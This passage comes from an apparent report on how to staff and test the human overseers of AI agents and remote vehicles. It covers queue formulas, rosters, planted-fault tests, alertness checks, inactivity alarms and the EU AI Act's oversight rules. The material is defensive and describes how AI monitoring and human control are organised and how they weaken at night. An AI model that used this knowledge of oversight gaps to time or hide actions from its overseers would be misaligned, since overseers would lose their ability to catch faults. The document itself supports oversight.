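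### What two companies' figures imply

Aurora's remote staff alternate between four 12-hour shifts one week and three the next, according to Interiano. They average 42 hours a week, so four crews cover exactly the 168 hours in a week, with nothing spare for leave. If everyone is away 20% of the time and the others fill in, each person has to average 52.5 hours in the weeks they work. Five people per post would be enough, since each would average 33.6 hours a week after leave (42 × 0.8), and 168 ÷ 33.6 = 5. Aurora may well have such a reserve, but its letter doesn't give staff numbers.

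Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, which takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. At 32 hours each, that implies a workforce of about 370, compared with about 330 at 36 hours and 420 at 28. These totals are inferences, not figures from Waymo, and half of its agents are in the Philippines, where hours and leave may differ. If the 70 excludes people on a break, the workforce is larger.

### How long requests wait

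The relief factor shows how many employees fill a seat, but not how many seats a request queue needs. Call centres estimate that with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote vehicle operators. Let

- λ be the average number of requests per hour
- μ be the number of requests one person can answer per hour
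- *A* = λ/μ be the average number of people busy
- *N* be the number of people on duty, which must be greater than *A*.

The probability that a request has to wait is

*P* = *X* ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*<sup>*N*−1</sup>/(*N*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*A*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*).

The average wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is *P* ÷ (*N*μ − λ) hours.

Suppose a company's agents send eight requests an hour at night, and each takes six minutes to answer. One person can answer ten an hour, so *A* is 0.8. With two people on duty, *X* is 0.32 × 2/1.2 = 0.533, and *P* is 0.533 ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.533) = 0.229. The average wait is 0.229 ÷ (20 − 8) = 0.019 hours, or 1.1 minutes.

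During the day the agents send 40 requests an hour, so *A* is 4. The company wants an average wait of less than three minutes. With five people the average would be 3.3 minutes, so the company needs six.

| | Day | Night, rested | Night, tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per hour | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Minutes per request | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| People on duty | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of time each is busy | 67% | 40% | 50% |
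| Average wait | 0.9 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Requests that wait over 10 minutes | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Average wait if one person is missing | 3.3 minutes | 24 minutes | Keeps growing |

The night team has a fifth of the work but needs a third of the staff, because two people are often both busy at once, while in a large team someone is usually about to become free. As a rule of thumb, the number of spare people needed grows with the square root of the load, so four times the work needs only about twice the spare staff. Night staff are idle 60% of the time, but cutting one of them would raise the average wait from one minute to 24.

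The last column assumes that fatigue makes each decision take 25% longer, which is an invented figure. Under that assumption, the formula gives an average wait more than twice as long. A third person would reduce the wait to about 20 seconds.

The average also doesn't show the longest waits. In an example from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a person must approve an AI agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more within 600 seconds, or the system refuses them. With the tired pair, about 9% of requests, or five or six in an eight-hour night, would pass that deadline before anyone looked at them. The true number would be slightly lower, because expired requests leave the queue, whereas Erlang C assumes every request waits until someone answers it.

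Besanson also points out that a company has to consider its staffing when it chooses which actions need approval. If a stricter rule doubled the night requests to 16 an hour, two rested people could still answer them all, but the average wait would rise from 1.1 minutes to almost 11.

How much a wait for an operator matters depends on the system. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models remotely driven lorries in the Netherlands, with one operator for every two vehicles. The average wait was under ten minutes, which is usually acceptable for a parked lorry, and the lorries still completed more than 95% of their tour distance.

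Staffing also depends on how many decisions each person can make. Six people sharing 320 requests in an eight-hour day would make about 53 decisions each. If the review budget is 40 decisions per person, the company needs eight people by day, even though six could keep the queue short.

### Handovers, surges and sudden absences

Half an hour of paid overlap at each of the 21 shift changes in a week adds 10.5 hours per seat. That raises the relief factor with breaks from 5.95 to about 6.3.

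A sudden absence matters most at night. If each person misses 3% of shifts at short notice, a team of two will be short-staffed on about 22 nights a year. The employer therefore needs either a third person on duty or a rested person who has agreed to come in if called.

Surges are harder to plan for, because Erlang C is accurate only if requests arrive independently. Goodall cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average moment, and they could all need help at once in an emergency.

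The San Francisco blackout shows how misleading an average can be. Waymo's vehicles crossed about 7,000 dark traffic lights. Even if every crossing had led to a 20-second question, answering them all would have taken about 39 hours of work, less than two people working around the clock could do in a day. Requests backed up anyway, so they must have come in bunches, taken much longer than 20 seconds, or both.

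*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) presents a method for staffing a remote vehicle centre when requests arrive in batches. If 30 agents share a database that fails, as in the earlier example, and each sends a six-minute request at once, two reviewers would be busy for 90 minutes. Six reviewers would need 30 minutes, but a rare fault doesn't justify keeping six people awake. Grouping the requests is better, because one decision can then pause all 30 agents.

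Waymo likewise reduced demand after the blackout by giving its vehicles information about power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company also told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. The phone line for emergency services needs extra staff for surges too, since San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times during the blackout, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

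When requests exceed what reviewers can handle, Reid and colleagues recommend that the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. At 3 a.m., slowing down and pausing agents are quick, but adding reviewers is not.

### One company, three rosters

Suppose a smaller company in Atlanta has agents that send eight requests an hour, day and night. Each agent pauses while it waits for an answer. The company wants two people at the desk whenever it is staffed, so it puts at least three on duty to allow for breaks and sudden absences. It considers three designs:

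- **Night shift.** Four crews of three rotate through eight-hour mornings, evenings and nights.
- **Two sites.** Atlanta and Perth each have two crews of three, who work 12-hour days.
- **On call.** Three crews of four work mornings and evenings. All four work in the morning, to clear the requests held overnight, and three work in the evening. From 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., software holds every request and pauses any agent that raises an alarm. Two people who aren't working the next morning are on call in case the pause fails.

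The letters in the table stand for crews, and all times are local.

| | Night shift: 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. starts | Two sites: Atlanta day, Perth day | On call: 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon | A, D, C | E, G | J, L |
| Tue | A, D, C | E, G | J, L |
| Wed | B, A, D | E, G | K, J |
| Thu | B, A, D | E, G | K, J |
| Fri | C, B, A | F, H | L, K |
| Sat | C, B, A | F, H | L, K |
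| Sun | D, C, B | F, H | J, L |

The night-shift design has 63 shifts a week. Each lasts 8.5 hours, including half an hour of overlap, for a total of 535.5 hours. Dividing by 32 gives 16.7, so the company needs 17 people. Twelve work in crews, and the other five fill in for absences and keep everyone's average within 40 hours.

Two sites need 525 hours, slightly less because there are fewer handovers. But each site needs 8.2 people, which rounds up to nine, for a total of 18. The on-call design needs 402.5 hours, or 13 people, with about 13 hours a week left over for late starts after a night page.

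| | Night shift | Two sites | On call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Weekly hours on duty between 2 and 6 a.m., all staff combined | 84 | 0 | 0, plus 56 on call |
| Average wait by day | 1.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes, once the backlog is gone |
| Average wait at night in Atlanta | 2.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Time for a person to stop an agent if the pause fails | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 10 minutes | 18 to 25 minutes |

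The waits of a few minutes assume two people at the desk, with night staff taking 7.5 minutes per request. The last row uses the times from the earlier example of Ben's page at 3 a.m. In the on-call design, 64 requests are waiting at 7 a.m., and the morning crew clears them by about 9:20. Each person is on call about one night a week.

If the requests can wait until morning, the on-call design is the best of the three. It needs four fewer people than the night shift, and nobody is on duty during the circadian low. If they can't wait, adding a second site removes the night work and requires only one extra employee, although that leaves out the cost of the office. A company that can't realistically open a second site needs the night shift and should budget for 17 people.

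### When the roster only works with overtime

If the company hires only the 12 people in crews A to D, it will be short by about 151 hours, or almost 18 shifts, every week, because 12 people at 32 hours supply only 384 hours. This is the most tempting mistake because every shift in the table has a crew and the average of 44.6 hours a week looks only slightly too long. If the 12 cover all the missing shifts themselves, they have to average almost 56 hours in the weeks when they aren't away.

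Overtime on this scale also means that anyone the company calls in for an emergency is already tired. If fatigue then leads to more sick leave, the remaining staff have to work even more. A manager can check for a shortage in advance by entering everyone's expected leave, sickness and training in the roster and setting overtime to zero. Any shift left empty shows that the company has too few people.

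From 2013 to 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired only two-thirds of the air traffic controllers that its staffing models called for, according to the National Academies' *Actions from federal government needed to alleviate air traffic controller staffing shortages*. By 2024, nearly a third of its facilities were at least 10% below the staffing standard. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Short-Handed* links these shortfalls to more overtime, longer working weeks and fatigue. The head of the FAA told Congress that the system "is designed to be chronically understaffed", according to the radio station WFMD.

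But overtime doesn't measure understaffing reliably. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) found that overtime use at facilities did not correlate with their staffing levels. Some sites may use overtime because they schedule badly, while others may avoid it by leaving positions empty. Regular overtime is still a good reason to redo the calculation, but a lack of overtime doesn't show that a site has enough people. Managers should also count missed breaks, cancelled leave, postponed training and hours when a seat was empty.

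## Testing whether the schedule works

A company can fill every shift and still have overseers who miss faults at 4 a.m. A year without incidents is weak evidence that overseers catch faults reliably. Suppose the night shift has three serious faults a year. Overseers who miss 20% of faults have a 51% chance of catching all three, and even those who miss half have a one-in-eight chance. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%, overseers would have to catch 29 faults in a row, which would take almost ten years.

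### Why a full roster isn't enough

In October 2024, the cargo ship Kairit nearly ran aground off Denmark with its required crew of eight on board. According to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (Marine Safety Investigation Unit, Malta, 2025), the chief officer started his watch at midnight after at most two hours' sleep. At about 5:40 a.m. he sent the lookout on a safety round, and soon fell asleep in his chair. Swedish and Danish coastal services called the ship repeatedly, but nobody answered until the captain arrived at 6:50 for his own watch. By then, the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the shore.

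The chief officer's recorded rest hours met the international rules, so an auditor who checked only the crew list and the rest records would have found nothing wrong.

Having two people on watch doesn't guarantee detection either. Davies (2026), in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, describes a 2022 collision near Jersey between a freight ship and a fishing boat that killed three people. The freight ship had two people on its bridge, but investigators found that the lookout, who had just returned from breakfast, was not properly part of the team. The crew had recently switched to eight hours on and eight hours off, which broke the minimum rest rules. The investigators estimated the crew's risk of a lapse in attention at 5.3 times the normal level.

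### Planted tests at airports

Planted faults can provide evidence missing from incident counts and rosters. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the scan again without the fake item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

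*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more fake items also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But detection was lower in the covert tests, at 79%. An overseer who catches 90% of planted faults may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones. Scores on planted faults are more useful for comparing hours or months than for estimating how many real faults get through.

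Staff can also get used to the tests. The average score rose above 90% over the four years, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. At first, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the end, the same reliability took 189 tests. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the data can't separate the two. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

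Some fake images are also easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images. They judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun on top of a small purse.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), the same researchers later measured how much the flaws matter by having 83 screeners search the same images. The screeners found fake items more easily when the items lined up badly with the rest of the bag. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but the estimate leaves out unlikely hiding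 places and images that screeners remember.

### Planting faults in an agent's work

For an AI agent, a planted test could be a fake request or log entry.

- **Make it harmless.** If a reviewer approves a fake request to delete a database, the software must discard the approval instead of passing it to the agent.
- **Copy real faults, and vary them.** If every test involves the same customer account, reviewers will soon look for the account instead of the fault.
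- **Choose random times.** Include the hours from 2 to 6 a.m. and both ends of a watch.
- **Add harmless cases that look suspicious.** Without them, an overseer who reported everything would get a perfect score.
- **Don't let "not a test" sound like "safe".** Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it contains no fake item. An overseer who reports a fault that nobody planted has probably found something more urgent than a test.

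Because planted faults can themselves improve detection, an employer that stops testing after a good result can't assume that detection will stay as high.

### How many tests a comparison needs

Suppose overseers catch 90% of planted faults by day and 80% at night. The number of tests needed in each period to detect this difference is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

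where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does.

Here, 1.96 × √0.255 is 0.990 and 0.84 × √0.25 is 0.420. Their sum is 1.410, and its square is 1.988. Dividing that by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 198.8, so the employer needs 199 tests by day and 199 at night.

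| Detection by day | Detection at night | Tests in each period | Nights needed, at two tests a night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85% | 686 | 343 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 | 100 |
| 90% | 70% | 62 | 31 |
| 90% | 60% | 32 | 16 |

The formula assumes that the results are independent, but ten tests on one bad night provide less information than ten tests spread over ten nights. If results from the same night have a correlation of 0.1, an employer that plants ten tests a night needs about 380 tests in each period instead of 199.

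### What a small team can do

A team that can't run hundreds of tests can still look for a large problem. Suppose it wants overseers to catch at least 90% of faults. It could plant 20 faults between 2 and 6 a.m., spread over several weeks, and act if the overseers miss five or more.

| True detection rate | Chance of missing five or more of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
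| 60% | 95% |

This rule rarely raises a false alarm and usually catches a serious decline. But it misses a fall to 80% more than half the time, so a pass doesn't prove that the night shift is as good as the day shift. The team should also wait for all 20 results before judging the schedule, because if it keeps checking the latest few, it will eventually find a bad run caused only by chance.

Response times can help because they show gradual slowing even when people catch every fault. Using the same planted faults on day and night shifts, with different overseers, prevents a few hard faults from distorting the comparison.

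A small team can also test its members' alertness. *Fatigue risk assessment of a Helicopter Emergency Medical Service crew* (Rose, ter Avest and Lyon, 2023) used reaction tests to see whether fatigue followed a predictable pattern among the medical crews of a British air ambulance service working their normal 24-hour rota.

### Records to keep by hour

Planted tests happen occasionally, but software can record ordinary work continuously. An employer should break these records down by hour of day and hour of shift.

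| Record | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Response time | Slower answers after 2 a.m., even if the daily average is good |
| Approval rate | A rise late in the shift, although the requests are similar |
| Time spent per review | A fall, or no extra time for hard requests |
| Missed tests | Misses that cluster in the same hours |
| Overtime | The same people repeatedly staying late |
| Swapped shifts | A swap that leaves someone with a short rest or an extra night |

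If every night shift starts at 11 p.m., 5 a.m. always comes six hours into it, so night records alone can't show whether poor performance at that hour is due to the time of day or the time on duty. Staggered start times help separate the two. So does testing people at the same points in day and night shifts, as Jing and colleagues did with intensive-care nurses. The nurses could take each test up to 30 minutes early or late, which makes the method practical in a busy workplace.

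The records should show who actually worked each shift. Ben may have 16 hours off between shifts on the published roster, but if he swapped with Ana, he may have had only eight.

### When reviews get faster

Suppose Chloe's average review time falls from six minutes to four over three months. She may have learned which parts of a request matter, or started approving requests out of habit. Her approval rate can't show which, since it could also rise if the agent improved.

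Planted faults are the best way to tell whether Chloe's speed comes from skill or inattention. If she still catches as many as before, it's probably skill, and the employer shouldn't slow her down. If she catches fewer, inattention is more likely.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests two other signs of declining attention: reviewers spend no more time on complex work than on simple work, and they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A skilled reviewer might approve a routine email in 30 seconds but should still slow down for a database deletion.

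It also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are judged by it. If an employer requires four minutes per review, reviewers can leave the page open for four minutes while they think about something else.

### Questions and reaction tests

Pre-shift questions like May Mobility's are easy to ask, but they depend on people judging their own tiredness. In a simulated firefighting deployment, *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations* found that the Samn-Perelli scale, a seven-point rating of tiredness, matched reaction tests better than the other self-ratings it compared. Employers should also ask how long people have slept in the past 24 hours and when they woke up. If the Kairit's chief officer had answered those questions honestly, the answers would have been a reason to give a seven-hour watch to someone else.

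Self-reports can't capture every lapse, because people don't notice when they fall asleep for a couple of seconds, as Leach points out in *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*. Investigators think this may have happened to the driver of a tram that derailed in Croydon, London, in 2016, killing seven passengers.

Reaction tests don't rely on people to judge their own fatigue. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, describe an air ambulance operator whose crew members take a three-minute test at different points in their duty schedule. A crew member fails by making 12 errors, counting both slow responses and false starts. Another employer would need to set its own threshold, ideally by comparing each person's results with their results when rested.

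*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* points out that controllers can't take a test lasting several minutes during live duty without diverting the attention it is supposed to measure. An overseer on continuous watch should take it at the end of a break, while someone else is still watching.

A good result at 11 p.m. is also weak evidence of how alert someone will be at 5 a.m., and a person who reacts quickly may still make a poor decision about an agent's request. A failed test is therefore a good reason to relieve someone, but a pass shouldn't be used to keep someone on shift who says they are too tired.

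### Alarms that demand a response

Ships have alarms to check that the officer on watch is awake. *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), issued by the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, sets the standard sequence. After each reset, the alarm stays silent for a set time of between 3 and 12 minutes, and then a light flashes. If the officer doesn't respond within 15 seconds, a buzzer sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds without a response, an alarm alerts the captain or a backup officer, and 90 seconds later an alarm alerts other crew members.

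At the longest setting, an officer who falls asleep just after a reset can sleep for 12.5 minutes before anyone else knows. At the Kairit's speed of eight knots, a ship would travel about 3 km in that time.

The alarm can't help if it is off, as it was on the Kairit. It was also off on the NCL Salten, a container ship that ran aground in Norway after an officer fell asleep, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway confirms bridge alarms were turned off before boxship grounded* (2025). *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, examined 81 accidents. Twenty involved a lone watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. Some crews saw the alarm as a nuisance.

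Other alarms are switched on but don't detect sleep. SWZ|Maritime's *Fatigue claims another victory results in vessel collision* (2026) describes a river towing vessel on which swinging cables and fans kept triggering the motion sensors while the lone operator slept. The vessel's barge hit a terminal and caused more than $1.5 million in damage.

An alarm can also make people less careful. The JTSB, Japan's transport accident investigator, describes a captain who was probably less alert because he trusted the alarm to wake him. It never sounded, because a badly aimed sensor picked up his movements as he dozed. On another ship, the captain dozed off and the ship hit a reef before the alarm's seven-minute timer ran out. That ship's alarm now has a three-minute setting.

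Accident investigations make these alarms seem to fail more often than they do, because when an alarm wakes an officer in time, there is rarely an accident to investigate. The Nautical Institute's *Seaways All Hands On Tech* (2026) says the alarms have undoubtedly woken sleeping officers, but it doesn't give a number.

An AI company could avoid some of these problems by letting real work, such as opening a log, reset the timer. If the overseer has been inactive for a while, the software could ask a question that requires looking at the display, such as which agent has the highest error rate. If the overseer doesn't answer within a minute, the software should call a colleague, and if the colleague doesn't answer either, it should pause the agents. The timer's length also has to be set by how quickly a fault can do harm, because ten minutes is too long if a fault can do permanent damage in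 five.

### Privacy and reporting without punishment

People have good reasons to distrust these checks. When the tram operator introduced an alertness monitor after the Croydon derailment, the drivers' union called strikes on two days, according to Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents*. An employer should agree with staff in advance what it will record, who can see it and when it will delete it. Recording missed prompts or test scores is usually enough, without filming someone's face all night.

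Punishment can also make the records unreliable. MAIB found that crews had falsified logbooks and records of rest to avoid penalties from their companies and port authorities. An overseer who loses pay for admitting to being tired at 3 a.m. has a similar reason to hide it. The employer should relieve overseers who report being tired, pay them for the full shift, and promise not to use the report in a disciplinary hearing.

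Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted tests, but this is fair only with a lot of data. Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 tests per screener at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. If overseers needed as many, someone who works 18 shifts a month with two tests per shift would need about six months. Until then, employers should use the results to change the schedule or offer training, not to set anyone's pay.

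### Rules for action

An employer should decide how it will respond to each possible result before testing starts. Otherwise, a manager who needs the agents' overnight work can explain away any bad result. The thresholds below are starting points rather than research findings.

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Overseers miss more tests near the end of a watch | Shorten the watch by five minutes |
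| They miss more in the last hours of both day and night shifts | Shorten the shift, or give them other work in those hours |
| Requests wait too long, although reviewers work at their normal speed | Add a person, or hold more requests until morning |
| Overseers miss five or more of 20 tests between 2 and 6 a.m. | Add a person so that everyone gets longer breaks, then plant 20 more |
| They miss five or more again | Suspend any night operation that depends on them |
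| An overseer doesn't answer a prompt and nobody can take over | Pause the system immediately |

If overseers really catch 90% of faults, they have a 0.2% chance of failing two sets of 20 tests in a row. If they catch 70% and the extra person makes no difference, the chance of failing both sets is 58%, so the rule will often allow a poor night shift to continue. That may be acceptable when the system being overseen is an agent that sorts documents. If a missed fault could kill someone, the employer should suspend night operation after the first failed set.

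During a suspension, overseers can practise at night on recordings or on agents working on copies of the data. The employer should restart night operation only after it has changed the schedule and the overseers have passed new tests during the same hours.

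## Whether AI oversight laws should set fatigue and staffing limits

An employer whose overseers keep failing planted tests at night may change nothing, since it doesn't have to report the failures to anyone outside the company. A law could prevent this by limiting overseers' hours, setting a minimum number of staff, or making the employer show that its overseers can do the job at 4 a.m.

### What the EU AI Act requires

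The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The main provision is Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives its text as of 27 July 2026, including that year's amendments.

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, overrule it, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

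None of these requirements covers hours, breaks or fatigue. The Act requires a stop button, but Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to be awake while the system is running.

The article sets a minimum number of people in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not limit their hours, so two people in the 12th hour of a night shift would satisfy it. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the work most likely to continue overnight.

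Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could argue that someone working a 12-hour night shift without relief isn't getting the necessary support. The deployer could reply that Article 26, as adopted in 2024, leaves it free to organise its own resources.

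Courts won't settle that argument soon. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's oversight requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws.

Article 14 offers one route to a fatigue limit, because it lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. The provider of a monitoring system could state in its instructions that nobody should watch the display for more than 30 minutes at a time. Deployers have to follow a high-risk system's instructions, so they would have to respect the limit. But providers have little reason to include one, because it would make their product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

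The Act also leaves most rules for motor vehicles to separate vehicle-safety laws. Article 14 therefore applies directly to a hiring tool that recruiters use during office hours, but not to a robotaxi fleet that runs all night.

### What guidance and draft standards add

A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), recommends training overseers and then assessing what they have learned. Its most useful addition is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. For example, an insulin system might suggest an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to spot and correct.

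This mode is a form of planted-fault test, but AESIA wants it to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real one. Someone who takes the test during daytime training is probably rested and expects mistakes, so a pass is weak evidence that they would catch the same error on a night shift. An employer could follow the guide and still learn more by running the test at 4 a.m. on a copy of the system.

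The guide's advice on workload is less helpful. AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even at high volume, though it acknowledges that this is often impossible. It sets no limit on how many decisions one person should make, or for how long. An employer that followed this advice without hiring more staff could find its reviewers approving actions without reading them.

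AESIA's insulin example also doesn't address night staffing. A doctor checks each dose before the patient receives it, and staff manage alerts from the system and the patient. The guide doesn't specify who does either job at 3 a.m., when a hospital would find them hardest to staff.

The European Commission's short online summary of Article 14 includes nothing about staffing beyond the two-person check. More detail could come from prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in draft when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. A standard would be a reasonable place for rules on breaks and workload, because experts can revise it more easily than a law.

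### Four models from other fields

**US nuclear plants** must follow numerical limits under Part 26 of the federal nuclear regulations, which caps the hours of staff in certain safety-related jobs and requires minimum breaks and days off. A plant needs a waiver to exceed a limit.

In 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changes to these rules as part of a broader move from prescriptive to performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. The changes to fatigue management are meant to reduce unnecessary administrative work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*. The law firm Pillsbury describes a new exception for events that force staff to stay on site. During such an event, a plant could replace the usual limits with its own fatigue controls for up to 60 days instead of requesting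 repeated waivers.

Any strict limit needs an exception for emergencies, but 60 days is a long time, because the effects of short nights build up within a week. The exception would be safe only if the plant's own controls protected sleep well. An AI law with a similar exception, perhaps for a major cyberattack, should make it expire after a few days unless a regulator extends it.

EU law requires organisations that employ air traffic controllers to have a rostering system that covers specified elements, including the longest period of duty, the longest time without a break, the minimum rest between duties, and the number of consecutive duties that extend into the night. Each organisation sets these limits itself, but must consult its controllers about them.

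A quiet tower and a busy control centre can therefore set different limits, but each has to write them down. A short-staffed employer may choose limits that fit the staff it has, so someone outside the organisation needs to check them against evidence, such as results from planted tests.

European night workers in any industry may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work if their job involves special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain. National law or collective agreements define which jobs count, so whether an AI overseer is covered could depend on the country. There is a good case for including continuous monitoring, which people find stressful as well as dull, and a weaker case for including work on a quiet request queue.

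**Drone operators in the United States** may soon have both hour limits and a workload limit. FAA (2025) proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people controlling them. The FAA's fact sheet describes an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators who directly oversee the aircraft.

Pilot Institute, an online flight school, lists the proposed limits for operations staff:

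- at most 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week
- at least ten continuous hours of rest in every 24
- at least one day off a week.

The NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots and drone operators, also reports the 50-hour week. Recreational flyers would be exempt from the duty and rest rules.

The daily limits overlap, because anyone who rests for ten hours in every 24 can't work for more than 14. In practice, the weekly cap does more to reduce fatigue, because someone who worked 14 hours a day would reach 42 hours after three days and could work only eight more that week.

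The workload rule is more flexible. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than one person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Pilot Institute adds that the manufacturer's manual would have to state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators.

Suppose the manual allows 20 aircraft per coordinator. A company that flies 100 aircraft then needs five coordinators on duty. To staff those positions around the clock, it needs about 26 employees, using the earlier relief factor of 5.25. The words "and emergency" matter because if a storm forces all 100 aircraft to land at once, each coordinator has 20 urgent problems. A ratio that works on a calm day may therefore be far too high.

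Part 108 was not yet final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it had been under federal review since 10 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December. The final version could have different duty limits, but they don't seem to have been the main dispute. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed who has right of way in the air, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). In January 2026, the agency invited more comments, but only on right of way and on the equipment that lets aircraft detect each other.

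### What the hour limits would allow

The table applies the drone limits that Pilot Institute lists and the European night-work cap to some possible weekly schedules for an overseer. It assumes the overseer's work counts as heavy mental strain.

| Week | Proposed drone limits | European night-work cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five eight-hour nights | Allowed | Allowed |
| Four 12-hour nights | Allowed | Shifts too long |
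| Three 14-hour nights | Allowed | Shifts too long |
| The 2-2-1 schedule | Only eight hours' rest before some shifts | 16 hours of work in the last 24 |

The drone limits would rule out the 2-2-1 schedule that the FAA's own controllers have long worked. But they would allow a 14-hour shift from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m., because the limits on Pilot Institute's list are the same for day and night. They would also allow four 12-hour nights in a row, the riskiest 48-hour week in Folkard and Lombardi's model.

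The European cap is stricter about length but doesn't stop an employer from scheduling five nights in a row. Neither rule limits how long someone watches a screen without a break, so an overseer could watch a live display continuously from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m., whereas an airport screener in the EU normally has to stop after 20 minutes. Daily and weekly limits prevent exhaustion from lost sleep, but they can't replace a rule on breaks.

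### Remote vehicle staff in US proposals

In the United States, recent political attention to remote robotaxi staff has been about other issues. After questioning seven companies, Markey (2026) asked the national road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate how they use remote assistance. In his letter of 31 March, he criticises the companies for refusing to disclose how often staff intervene, and objects to wide differences in where staff work, how well qualified they are, and how much connection delay the companies accept.

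The letter doesn't mention working hours or fatigue, even though four of the companies had told Markey what hours their staff work. The omission is surprising, because Aurora's 12-hour night shifts are easier to assess than the effect of an extra 100 milliseconds. Markey also accepts that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard, in which case their alertness matters.

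Markey asked for an investigation rather than a limit on hours, but one could collect the evidence needed to set a limit. NHTSA could ask each company how many people are on duty in each hour of the week, how many requests they answer, and what their error rate is by local time.

The proposed drone rule would guarantee ten hours' rest to someone who oversees parcel deliveries. In his letter, Markey doesn't ask for the same protection for someone who advises a car carrying passengers.

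### The case for legal requirements

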